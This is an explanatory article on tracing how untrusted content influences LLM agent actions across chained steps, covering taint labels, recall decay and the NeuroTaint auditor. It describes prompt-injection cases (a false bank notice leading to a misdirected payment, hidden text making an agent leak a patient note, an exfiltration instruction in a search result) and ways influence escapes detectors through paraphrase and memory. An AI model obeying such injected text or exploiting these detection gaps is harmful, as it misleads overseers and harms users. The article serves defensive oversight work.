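# How detection errors add up when information passes through many AI model steps

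## What does it mean to detect influence through a chain of model steps?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses an action and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Much of the text agents work with has already passed through a model, such as summaries of web pages, notes from an earlier session or instructions from another agent. People who oversee agents often need to know whether a particular input influenced a particular action, for instance whether a false statement on a web page led to a payment four steps later. Automatic detectors can help, but they miss some cases, and the misses add up as the chain gets longer. The problem comes from computer security, where researchers have tracked how information flows through programs since the 1970s.

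In indirect prompt injection, an attacker steers an agent without having access to it, by placing instructions in a web page, email or shared database that the agent will later read. Ordinary mistakes can also influence an agent this way. For example, an agent that reads an out-of-date bank account number in a trade directory can send a payment to the wrong account.

Chains are likely to get longer as agents take on longer jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, rates agents by the length of task at which they succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research. METR measures hours of human work rather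 than model steps, but an agent that works for longer will normally fetch more pages, save more notes and hand out more briefs before it acts.

### An example with four steps

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is researching a supplier, Northgate Pumps. It fetches a trade directory page containing a false notice about the supplier's bank account. The agent summarises the page, saves a note to its memory and later uses the note to brief a second agent, which emails the accounts department.

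| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page (source) | Notice to customers: from May, Northgate Pumps accepts payment only into its new account, ending 4471. |
| Hop 1: summary | According to the directory, Northgate makes industrial pumps, employs 40 people and changed banks in May (new account ends 4471). |
| Hop 2: memory note | Northgate Pumps: pay into account ending 4471. |
| Hop 3: brief to the second agent | Ask accounts to settle the overdue Northgate invoice. Account ends 4471. |
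| Hop 4: email (sink) | Please pay the attached Northgate invoice today. Their account ends in 4471. |

The source is the point where untrusted, private or false content enters the system, here the fetched page. The sink is an action or output that matters, here the email. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, and a sink as any tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect. A hop is one step in which a model turns its input into new text or a decision. The depth K is the number of hops from source to sink. The email counts as the last hop as well as the sink because a model wrote it, so K = 4 here.

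The words "according to the directory" are present after hop 1 but missing after hop 2, so from then on the account number reads like something the company knows. An item that loses its untrusted or unverified status through rewriting has been laundered, whether or not an attacker is involved. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this happens through memory. When a conversation is condensed into a note, the trigger for an action survives, but the malicious wording and the mark of the source disappear.

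A source influences a sink if the sink would have been different with neutral content in the source's place. For example, if we replace the bank notice with a line about opening hours and run the four hops again, the email will contain a different account number or none. Models vary their wording from run to run, so two emails written from the same page will rarely match exactly. The comparison therefore has to focus on the details that matter (payee, amount, account) or cover many runs.

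Influence also differs from support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording agent runs, distinguishes the two: an agent may act on a tool's output that gives it no good reason to act, and a false note in memory can lead to an action without being evidence for anything. Influence doesn't imply harm either. If the directory had listed the correct account, the page would have influenced the email just as much.

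Taint labels and lineage records help an overseer detect influence. A taint label marks a piece of data as derived from an untrusted source. Lineage records which earlier items each new item derives from. For example, it might show that an email derives from a brief, which derives from a note, which derives from a summary of a page. Even a complete lineage can fail to show which items had any influence. If an agent read thirty pages before writing its note, all thirty are in the note's lineage, though perhaps only one made any difference to it.

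Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Say the second agent sends 1,000 emails in a month, and untrusted pages influenced 100 of them. The detector flags 120 emails, 90 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of influenced emails that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that were influenced, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. The 90% figure is end-to-end recall because it covers the whole chain from page to email. Per-hop recall covers a single hop, such as the share of page-derived notes that a detector flags when it can compare them with the summary. Under simple assumptions, per-hop recalls multiply, so end-to-end recall can be low even when each per-hop recall is high.

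### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out a mathematical model of information flow in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, every stored object belongs to a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The operator ⊕ combines classes. If a program computes f(a, b) from a in class A and b in class B, the result belongs to A ⊕ B, the lowest class that may receive information from both. A file computed from medical and financial records is therefore classed as both, and may go only to places cleared for both. Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

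The most important property of the relation → for long chains is that it is transitive. Denning points out that a sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is secure. A program that applies the rule at every step is as safe over ten thousand steps as over one. This guarantee requires the rule to hold every time, so it does not apply to a detector that catches 95% of cases per step.

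Denning also distinguished explicit flow, where a statement copies or computes a value, from implicit flow, where a value determines whether another statement runs. For example, suppose b is nonzero before the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment to b never ran.

This defeats trackers that update labels only when an assignment happens. Denning shows how with a short program by J. S. Fenton. The program sets b and c to false, then sets c to true if a is false, then sets b to true if c is false. At the end b always equals a, yet b has the lowest label. When a is true, the program never writes to c after the start, so c never picks up a's label and can't pass it to b. Denning then splits the program between two processes that run one after the other. The leak remains even if each process carries a label that can only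 rise, because the first process's label lapses when that process ends. An agent that finishes a session and leaves a note for the next one is in much the same position.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) describes a working system for tracking data on Android phones. The system marks data according to the interface it arrives through, without inspecting its content. Data from the GPS receiver gets a location mark, and data from the address book gets a contacts mark. TaintDroid stores these marks in a 32-bit tag beside each variable, with one bit for each kind of mark, and updates the tags by fixed rules. Copying a variable copies its tag, adding two variables gives the result the union of their tags, and assigning a constant clears the tag. When an app sends data through the network connection, which is the sink, TaintDroid reads the data's tag and logs the event.

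In 30 popular apps, TaintDroid correctly flagged 105 transmissions of tainted data, 37 of which Enck and colleagues judged clearly legitimate. Such a tracker shows where data came from, but someone still has to decide whether the flow was acceptable. TaintDroid also mislabels some data. To save memory, it keeps one tag per array, so a tainted value in one slot taints whatever an app later reads from any other slot. It does not follow implicit flows, because doing so would require analyzing the program's code, slow the phone and label too much data. Enck and colleagues accept that a malicious app could use implicit flows to evade the tracker.

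### Why a language model breaks the method

A taint tracker treats a call to a language model as a single operation with thousands of inputs. The model computes each output word from all the text in its context, so applying Denning's rule literally would attach every label in the context to every output word. TaintDroid has the same problem with arrays, but on a much smaller scale.

A more precise answer has to come from the text itself, which may contain very little evidence. The memory note shares no memory address with the web page. In the Northgate example, the two share four digits, but a summary can lose every word of the original. Cai and colleagues describe a case where hidden text on a web page directs a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished analyst language and include it in its report. The patient's diagnosis and treatment reach the report, but no exact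 string from the hidden text does.

TaintDroid had a small version of this problem because it could not monitor the phone's native code. Enck and colleagues worked out how each native method's outputs depend on its inputs, and had TaintDroid set the tags to match when the method returned. This was feasible for a limited set of methods with known behaviour. For a language model, the only description of this dependence that is certain to be correct is that the output may depend on anything in the context.

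### Three kinds of flow

Cai and colleagues sort the flows from source to sink into three classes.

**Explicit content** is any part of the source that is still present in the sink or recoverable from it, perhaps in other words. The account number 4471 in the email is an example.

**Control influence** occurs when the source changes a decision but none of its content appears in the output. Suppose the directory page had instead carried a false report that Northgate had lost its safety certificate. The second agent emails an order to a rival firm, and the email discusses the rival's pumps, prices and delivery dates. Nothing in the email resembles the page, but without the page the order would have gone to Northgate. This is Denning's implicit flow, except that the "if" is inside the network rather than in a line of code an analyst can read.

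The formal definition uses the same test as influence in general, which compares the actual run Π with a run Π′ in which neutral content ε replaces the source's text. Control influence exists if the tool call in Π is missing from Π′ or has different arguments there, and no fragment of the source is recoverable from the arguments in Π. The definition covers only calls that took place, so an audit of sinks will miss a page that persuades an agent not to send a warning.

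Control influence can occur together with copied text. Cai and colleagues illustrate control influence with a poisoned search result that directs an agent to submit all its results to an attacker's server. The agent's call contains the server's address exactly as it appears on the poisoned page, so a simple string search would detect this case. Control influence is hard to detect when no such text is copied.

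In **delayed reuse**, the source and the sink are in different sessions, with stored memory between them. The purchasing agent saves its note on Monday, and the second agent gets its brief from that note on Thursday. Thursday's log contains a legitimate lookup and an ordinary email, but not the web page. Delayed reuse describes when the influence arrives, so it can occur with either explicit content or control influence, which describe how it arrives. The bank account would reach Thursday's email as explicit content, and the report about the certificate as control influence.

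### Three designs for a detector

One approach is to pass the label along at every hop. A detector compares each new text with its immediate input and copies the label if it finds that the text derives from that input. TaintDroid does this with fixed rules instead of a detector. The comparisons are relatively easy because a summary usually resembles its source page more closely than the final email does. However, an error at one hop affects later hops. If the detector misses the link at hop 2, the note enters memory without a label, so there is no label to copy at hops 3 and 4.

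Another is to wait until the sink and compare it directly with the source. NeuroTaint, the auditing system that Cai and colleagues built, works this way. While the agent runs, NeuroTaint records lineage in a graph and saves it with each item that goes into memory. Afterwards it takes each sink, collects the sources with a path to it and tries a series of text comparisons, from cheap to expensive:

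- a search for a random token that NeuroTaint added to the source's text when it arrived;
- a measure of shared character sequences;
- a comparison of embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning;
- the same comparison against small chunks of the source, so that one planted sentence does not get lost in a long page.

If these find nothing, another model reads the agent's history with the source blanked out and predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint reached a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921 on 400 test scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves.

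Comparison at the sink uses no intermediate verdicts, so a miss at an earlier step can't drop a label, but it has to recognise the source after all four rewrites. It also needs the source's text and an unbroken lineage to identify which source to compare with the email. The prediction step blanks out one source at a time. If two directories carried the same false report about Northgate's certificate, removing either one would leave the decision unchanged, and the step would flag neither.

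In the remaining design, the platform gives data a fixed origin label when it enters. The label depends only on the channel the data came through, not on what the data says, and is stored outside the text. Because the model doesn't write the label, rewriting the text cannot remove it. TaintDroid's GPS mark is an origin label. For agents, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes that the platform store each memory item with its source, its trust level, its history of transformations and a mark for anything derived from outside observations. A gate then checks this record before a risky action.

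Such a system still needs a rule for which outputs inherit the label. The simplest is conservative propagation, which labels every output of a model that has read tainted data as tainted. The overseer then learns whether the page could have influenced the email, but not whether it did. Cai and colleagues make this objection to FIDES, an earlier information-flow system for agents. As they describe it, FIDES flags any path from a web-scraping tool to a report-writing tool, so it would flag a legitimate research report along with the one that leaked the patient's details. Knowing that a web page could have supplied an account number may be enough to justify holding a payment until someone checks the number, but it is not enough to identify which of thirty pages misled the agent.

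## How does accuracy fall as steps are added?

When a detector passes a label from step to step, a single miss loses it, so each added step lowers the chance that the label reaches the sink.

### The product rule

Suppose 1,000 chains like the one in the Northgate example each start from a tainted page that influences the final email. At each hop, the detector copies 95% of the remaining labels. That leaves labels on 950 summaries after hop 1, about 903 notes after hop 2, 857 briefs after hop 3, and 815 emails after hop 4. End-to-end recall is therefore about 81%.

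In general, let r1 be the share of labels that survive hop 1, r2 the share of the remaining labels that survive hop 2, and so on. End-to-end recall over K hops is the product of these shares:

R(K) = r1 × r2 × ... × rK

If recall is the same at every hop, R(K) = r^K.

| Recall per hop | 5 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

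*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for the chance that an agent gets every step of a task right. That chance falls below one half at 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and at 14 steps if each is 95% reliable.

A product of numbers below one is never larger than its smallest factor, so end-to-end recall cannot exceed the recall of the weakest hop. If nine hops have a recall of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.60, end-to-end recall is 0.55. Making the other nine perfect would raise it only to 0.60.

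To reach a target recall R over K hops, each hop needs a recall of r = R^(1/K). For 90% recall over ten hops, each hop needs about 0.9895, or one miss in 95. Over twenty hops, each needs about 0.9947, or one miss in 190. Doubling the number of hops roughly halves the miss rate allowed at each one.

### False labels

Detectors also label clean items by mistake, and label passing copies those mistakes to later hops. Let r be the chance that an existing label survives a hop, and f the chance that an unlabelled item gains a label there. If a share x of items has a label before the hop, the share afterwards is

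rx + f(1 − x) = f + (r − f)x

At the start, every tainted item has a label (x = 1) and no clean item does (x = 0). Each hop adds the same f to both groups' shares, so f cancels when we subtract one share from the other. The gap between the shares therefore shrinks to r − f times its previous size at each hop, and after K hops it is (r − f)^K.

The table below uses r = 0.95 and f = 0.02. The last column gives precision when 1% of all items are tainted.

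| Hops | Tainted items with a label | Clean items with a label | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 5 | 78% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 63% | 15% | 4% |
| 20 | 45% | 22% | 2% |

The 63% at ten hops is slightly above the product rule's 60% because some tainted items lose their label and later gain one by mistake. With more hops, the labeled share of both groups approaches f/(1 − r + f), which is 29% here, and a label then gives no information about where an item came from.

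Precision falls much faster than recall. If 100 of 10,000 items are tainted, then after ten hops 63 of them have a label, but so do about 1,460 of the 9,900 clean items. A reviewer would have to read about 24 labelled items to find one tainted item. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for break-ins. Real intrusions are so rare that false alarms limit such a system's usefulness more than missed attacks do, and Axelsson estimated that the false alarm rate might have to be as low as one in 100,000. In the example here, f would have to be about 0.0008 instead of 0.02 for half the labels at ten hops to be correct.

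If the detector makes both kinds of mistake with the same probability p, then r − f = 1 − 2p. Information theorists know this case as a chain of noisy channels, each of which flips a bit with probability p. A problem set from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, asks students to show that n such channels act like a single channel with error probability ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^n), and that the output eventually reveals nothing about the input. (Information theory also limits what any reader of the final text can recover, whatever labels it uses.)

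### Checking against the source at every hop

A label-passing detector compares each text with the one before it. Another detector could compare every text in the chain with the original source and raise an alarm if any comparison finds a match. One success is then enough. If r1 to rK now stand for the recall of these separate checks, and their misses are independent, the chance of catching the influence somewhere along the chain is

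1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)...(1 − rK)

The difference between label passing and repeated checks is large for weak detectors. With four hops and a recall of 0.5 at each, label passing catches 6% of cases and repeated checks catch 94%. Later checks will usually be harder, because the text has moved further from the source. But even if recall falls from 0.9 at the first check to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 at the next three, the four checks together catch 99% of cases.

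Repeated checks barely improve precision. Ten checks with a false alarm rate of 2% each will flag 18% of clean items at least once, about as many as label passing does. The checks also need an intact lineage record. If each hop breaks the record 1% of the time, only 90% of records are intact after ten hops, so the product rule applies to the lineage instead of the label. Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, makes only one such check, at the sink.

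A system can combine the two approaches by passing labels along and checking against the source to restore missing ones. Suppose that labels on tainted items survive each hop with probability 0.95 and that a check restores a quarter of the missing ones at each hop. Even with this weak check, recall levels off at 0.25/(0.05 + 0.25), or 83%, however long the chain gets.

Wang and colleagues find a similar effect in a model where, at each step, an agent's error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering from an error at each step, about 60% survive. These parameters are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why the chance of correcting a mistake later can matter as much as the chance of making it.

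### When some items are harder than others

The calculations so far assume that every item has the same recall. In practice, an account number is easy to trace because its digits either match or don't, while a page that only influences a decision is much harder to trace. Suppose labels on 90% of tainted items survive each hop with probability 0.99, and labels on the other 10% survive with probability 0.59. The average survival probability is 0.95, so the product rule gives a recall of 36% after twenty hops, but the actual recall is 0.9 × 0.99^20 + 0.1 × 0.59^20, or 74%.

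The general result here is Jensen's inequality. Let p be an item's own recall per hop and let E stand for the average over items. Then

E[p^K] ≥ (E[p])^K

because p^K is a convex function of p. Its graph curves upward, so the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at the average point. For K greater than 1, the two sides are equal only if every item has the same p. When items vary, labels therefore last longer than the product of average recalls predicts.

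But the higher total can mislead an overseer. After ten hops in this example, 90% of the easy items still have their labels, but only 0.5% of the hard ones do. An attacker who knows what the detector is bad at tracing will use that, so average recall on ordinary traffic will be a very poor guide to recall against the attack.

Such a mix also makes a detector appear to improve with depth, even though no item becomes easier to trace. The detector loses 5% of labels at hop 1 but only about 1% at hop 10, because nearly all the hard items have lost their labels by then.

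Researchers disagree about how to explain a similar pattern in AI agents. The philosopher Toby Ord once suggested that an agent's chance of failing stays constant for each minute of a task. He gave up this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found declining failure rates for every model. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the data could also come from a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate. Success rates for tasks of different lengths can't distinguish the two explanations.

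Zhao proposes running each task more than once, and the idea carries over to labels. If an item with per-hop recall p goes through the same K hops twice, its label survives both runs with probability p^K × p^K = p^(2K). The share of items that keep their label both times should therefore equal the recall of a single chain twice as long. In the example, 74% of items would keep their label in both ten-hop runs, compared with 66% if all items were equally hard and recall over ten hops were still 81%.

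This test still works only if the early hops of a long chain are as easy as the same hops in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. The largest cause appeared to be the longer lists in the prompt. A detector that reads an agent's whole history might have the same problem, so recall measured on short chains may overestimate recall on long ones.

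The problem may be avoidable if each step has a small input. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a disk-moving puzzle into single moves and gives each move to a separate agent. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Summaries and memory notes rarely have a known correct answer, as each move in the puzzle does, but a detector that compares two short texts at a time also has a task that stays the same size at every step.

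### When one miss makes another more likely

Differences between items are one reason hops may not be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the effect of dependence with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one of them succeeds every time. The two success rates alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

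For labels, a monitor that can check only one of every two hops would produce the last case. It checks each hop half the time but never checks both, so no label survives both hops.

The exact product rule avoids this problem by using conditional rates. It multiplies recall at hop 1 by recall at hop 2 among items that still have their label after hop 1, and so on. The shares at the start of this section were defined this way. The formula goes wrong when someone measures recall at each hop on a fresh, correctly labelled set of items and multiplies the results.

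Positive dependence is probably more common than the budget example, since an item that is easy to trace at one hop is often easy at the next. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, worked out what follows from it while studying machines whose parts tend to fail together. Let Xk be 1 if step k succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variables are associated if any two quantities that can only rise when more steps succeed have a covariance of at least zero. For associated variables,

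P(all succeed) ≥ P(X1 = 1) × P(X2 = 1) × ... × P(XK = 1)

P(all fail) ≥ P(X1 = 0) × P(X2 = 0) × ... × P(XK = 0)

The first line holds because neither X1 nor the product X2X3...XK can fall when more steps succeed, so their covariance is at least zero. The average of X1X2...XK is therefore at least the product of the averages of X1 and X2X3...XK. Repeating the argument splits off the remaining factors one at a time. Swapping successes and failures gives the second line.

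The first inequality means that the product of separately measured recalls is a lower bound for label passing. The second means that repeated checks all miss together at least as often as they would if they were independent, so the formula in the previous part is an upper bound. Positive dependence therefore raises recall in label passing but lowers it in repeated checks.

There is some evidence of the first effect in agents. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on subtasks in simulated web services, both separately and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks. Multiplying that rate across 20 subtasks predicts a 35% success rate, but the model completed 72.7% of the 20-subtask chains. Across all the models, on the nine sets of chains that passed a screening test, the prediction was 41% and the result was 74%. For chains of two subtasks,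 both were about 84%.

Wan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is positive dependence, meaning that models that handle the early parts of a chain well also tend to handle the later parts well. The second is that the grader checks only the final answer and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so a model can pass without getting every step right. The benchmark does not show how much each explanation contributes. Labels face a stricter condition, because one missed hop loses the label unless something later restores it.

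*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positively correlated errors make success over a long task much less likely than the product rule predicts. Its appendix bases this on the fact that correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps. But if the average number of failures stays the same, correlation tends to concentrate them in fewer runs, so more runs have no failures. For example, if two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, but the bound in the appendix allows at most 75%. If success on long tasks does fall faster than the product rule predicts, a better explanation is that individual steps get harder in longer tasks, as Zhao found.

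### Shared blind spots

Dependence is a more serious problem for repeated checks, because their whole advantage comes from one check catching what another missed. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee analysed the same problem in software in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the share of all possible versions that fail on input x. For two versions chosen at random,

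P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if the versions failed independently, and the second is the variance in difficulty between inputs. Even when the teams never talk to each other, their versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

The same formula works for detectors if θ(x) is the chance that a check misses item x. Suppose every check always misses the same 4% of items, and each check has a 6.25% chance of missing any other item. The average miss rate is 10%, so if misses were independent, two checks would both miss 1% of items and ten would all miss one in ten billion. But two checks both miss 4.4% of items and ten all miss 4%, which more checks of the same kind can't reduce.

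Panels of language models that judge other models' answers show how common shared errors are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Researchers often summarise such results as an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper about labelling shopping data, found a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, which made them equivalent to about 2.6. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

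The effective number describes how much averaging the votes reduces random error. It doesn't give the chance that every judge misses the same item, so we can't use it in the formula for repeated checks. These judges also weren't tracing influence. But detectors that rely on similar language models could easily share blind spots. *The Hallucination Snowball* found that two detectors in a chain of agents together caught 76% of errors, less than the 84% expected if they missed errors independently.

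Using different models helps only partly. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

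Checks that work in different ways may do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams write using different methods, and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. An overseer therefore has reason to combine a language model with a different kind of check, such as an exact search for account numbers or a random token added to the source, instead of asking a second language model the same question.

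### Several paths from source to sink

Information can also reach a sink by more than one path. Suppose the purchasing agent writes two summaries of the directory page, one about the supplier's products and one about payment, and saves a note from each. Both notes mention the new account, and the brief to the second agent draws on both. The email should get the label if it survives along either path.

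With a recall of 0.95 at each hop, a single path of four hops delivers the label 81% of the time. The two paths here raise that to 89%. They share their last two hops, the brief and the email, so the extra path protects the label only before those hops. The chance that at least one note has a label is 1 − (1 − 0.95²)², or 99%, and the label then has to survive both shared hops, which brings recall down to 89%. Two completely separate paths would deliver the label 97% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.95⁴)² ≈ 0.97.

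*STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lecture notes by Arne Huseby and Kristina Dahl, gives a general method for such networks. Recall is at least as high as the product along the best single path, here 81%. The upper limit comes from cuts, which are sets of hops that block every path if they all fail. The brief is a cut by itself, so recall can't exceed 95%. Both limits remain valid if the hops are positively associated, so an overseer can use them without knowing how strong the dependence is.

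More paths also produce more false labels. If an agent reads thirty clean pages and the detector wrongly labels 2% of clean pages, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the thirty gets a label. A rule that labels the agent's note whenever any input has a label would therefore wrongly label almost half of such notes.

### When the influence itself fades

An unlabelled email is a missed detection only if the page still influences the email. The detector is right to leave it unlabelled if the false bank notice drops out of the summary at hop 1, or if a later agent looks up the correct account and uses that instead.

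Recall at depth K should therefore count only items that the source still influences at depth K. Suppose 100 chains start from a false page, but only 40 of the final emails would be different without that page. A detector flags 36 of these 40 emails and 4 of the other 60. Its recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Dividing all 40 flags by the 100 chains would give 40%, which wrongly suggests that most of the labels were lost.

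This distinction can also make a detector look worse. Recall among the surviving cases will be lower than recall at the start of the chain if influence mostly survives in forms that are hard to trace, and higher if exact details such as account numbers survive best. We can't use the product rule to predict which will happen, because it describes what happens to labels.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured how an untrusted source's influence fades along a chain of agents. Three agents in a row judged whether a Taiwanese official should be recalled from office, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the first agent saw ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments shifted the first agent's view by 0.171 compared with matched runs that had no comments.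 The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, a fall of 54% over two handoffs.

The later agents had their own evidence, including Wikipedia articles and the official's Facebook posts. When they received a view that differed from the one they would have formed from this evidence alone, they changed the received view 42% of the time. In another set of runs, all three agents saw the comments. This gave the source more paths to the final answer, and more of the shift remained.

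Influence may not fade like this in every chain. The second agent in the Northgate example has no other information about the supplier's bank account, so it has no basis for correcting the number. The false number could pass through twenty more hops and still send the payment to the wrong account.

Hsu and colleagues also found that influence can remain when the text contains almost no trace of it. They used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and it marked only 4.9% of the first agent's written reasons as repeating a claim from the comments. The views that came with the other 95.1% still shifted by 0.147. A detector that searched those reasons for the comments' claims would find nothing, and it would miss a real influence in each case where the comments had changed the judgement.

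An average shift does not show which judgements the comments affected. If the shift falls by about half, the comments could have stopped having an effect in half the cases, or they could have had half the effect in all of them. To score a detector on individual items, evaluators have to repeat the comparison with neutral content several times for each item, at the depth where they want to measure recall.

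## How accurate are today's taint trackers for language-model agents?

Trackers for ordinary programs are a useful reference point because they still miss many flows after decades of refinement. FlowDroid, a widely used tool, analyzes an Android app's code, without running it, to find paths by which private data could leak. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) tested FlowDroid on DroidBench, which has 190 test cases with known answers. FlowDroid's precision was 0.83 and its recall was 0.42, so it missed more than half of the real flows.

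Many misses involve code that the tool can't resolve. For example, an app can use reflection to choose which method to call while it is running, and a tool that only reads the code may be unable to determine which method that will be. Allowing for every possible method makes the tool report flows that never happen, while ignoring the call makes it miss real ones. Native code and messages between parts of an app present the same tradeoff. FlowDroid relies on hand-written descriptions of how Android behaves, and it can miss flows through anything they don't cover.

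Miazzo and colleagues report an F1 score for each category of test. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. FlowDroid scored 1.00 on programs with several threads, but 0.17 on messages between components and zero on both native code and implicit flows.

Miazzo and colleagues also gave the test cases to language models, which explored the decompiled code with search tools. Gemini 3 Flash had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95, and Qwen3.5-27B had 0.87 and 0.89. On implicit flows, Gemini had an F1 score of 0.94, but Qwen scored only 0.22.

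The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. FlowDroid ran in its default configuration, without the extensions that other researchers have built to address its weaknesses. DroidBench has also been public for years, so its test cases may have been in the models' training data. In five real apps, Gemini reported 17 flows that FlowDroid hadn't, and 16 of them were real, but it also missed several that FlowDroid reported.

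Program code contains the steps through which information flows. An agent's log records what went into a model and what came out, but not how the input led to the output, so a tracker for agents has to infer that connection.

### How NeuroTaint traces a flow

NeuroTaint, the auditing system from Cai and colleagues, doesn't raise an alarm just because its lineage graph contains a path from a source to a sink. The path only determines which sources it will compare with the sink, using these tests in order:

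1. **Canary string.** Finding the source's random token in the sink is close to proof of a flow, but the test fails whenever a model leaves the token out.
2. **Longest common subsequence.** NeuroTaint divides the length of the text that source and sink share by the length of the shorter one. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a flow.
3. **Embedding similarity.** NeuroTaint measures the angle between the two texts' embeddings. The threshold is a cosine of 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
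4. **Fragment matching.** NeuroTaint repeats the embedding comparison with chunks of a few sentences and uses the best match.
5. **Counterfactual judge.** If nothing has matched, a language model predicts whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral line, such as "No relevant information found", in the source's place.

The 15% threshold in the second test makes sense only for unbroken runs of text. A subsequence can normally contain gaps, but if gaps were allowed here, almost any email would share far more than 15% of its letters, in order, with a long web page. In the Northgate example, the longest unbroken run shared by the bank notice and the email is the supplier's name with a space on each side. That is 11 of the email's 76 characters, or 14%, just below the threshold. An email with the correct account number would get the same score, because the test measures how much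 text matches, regardless of whether that text matters.

Fragment matching has a different weakness, which is that the more chunks a page has, the more likely one of them is to resemble the sink by chance. In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a system that traces each sentence of an agent's answer to the user's prompt, a web page or the model's own knowledge. When the system compared each answer sentence with every input sentence, it identified the right type of source only 41% to 57% of the time, depending on which model wrote the answers. A typical web page had thousands of sentences and the prompt had two or three, so the closest match was often a web page sentence by chance. Comparing only the best passage from each document raised accuracy to between 66% and 79%. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 63 to 70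 sentences from each.

The counterfactual judge is the only test that can find control influence when no text was copied. However, it predicts what the agent would have done instead of running the agent again. Its confidence score is the model's own estimate, which Cai and colleagues did not calibrate.

### What NeuroTaint found and missed

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they wrote by adapting common templates to 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from a source is supposed to reach or change the sink. The other half have no such flow, though most still contain both a source and a sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each scenario five times and counted a flow as detected if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs.

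NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. Recall depended on the type of evidence that connected the source to the sink:

| Main evidence of the flow | Flows | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | 15 | 15 | 1.000 |
| Shared strings | 45 | 45 | 1.000 |
| Matching fragments | 15 | 15 | 1.000 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 0.882 |
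| Changed decision | 40 | 37 | 0.925 |

Ten of the 13 misses were flows that could be detected only by similarity of meaning. Seven of these passed through several rewrites, two crossed between sessions or agents, and one was a deliberately borderline case. Cai and colleagues explain that repeated paraphrasing reduced the similarity until it fell below the threshold. In the other three misses, the source changed a decision but left little trace in the sink's arguments.

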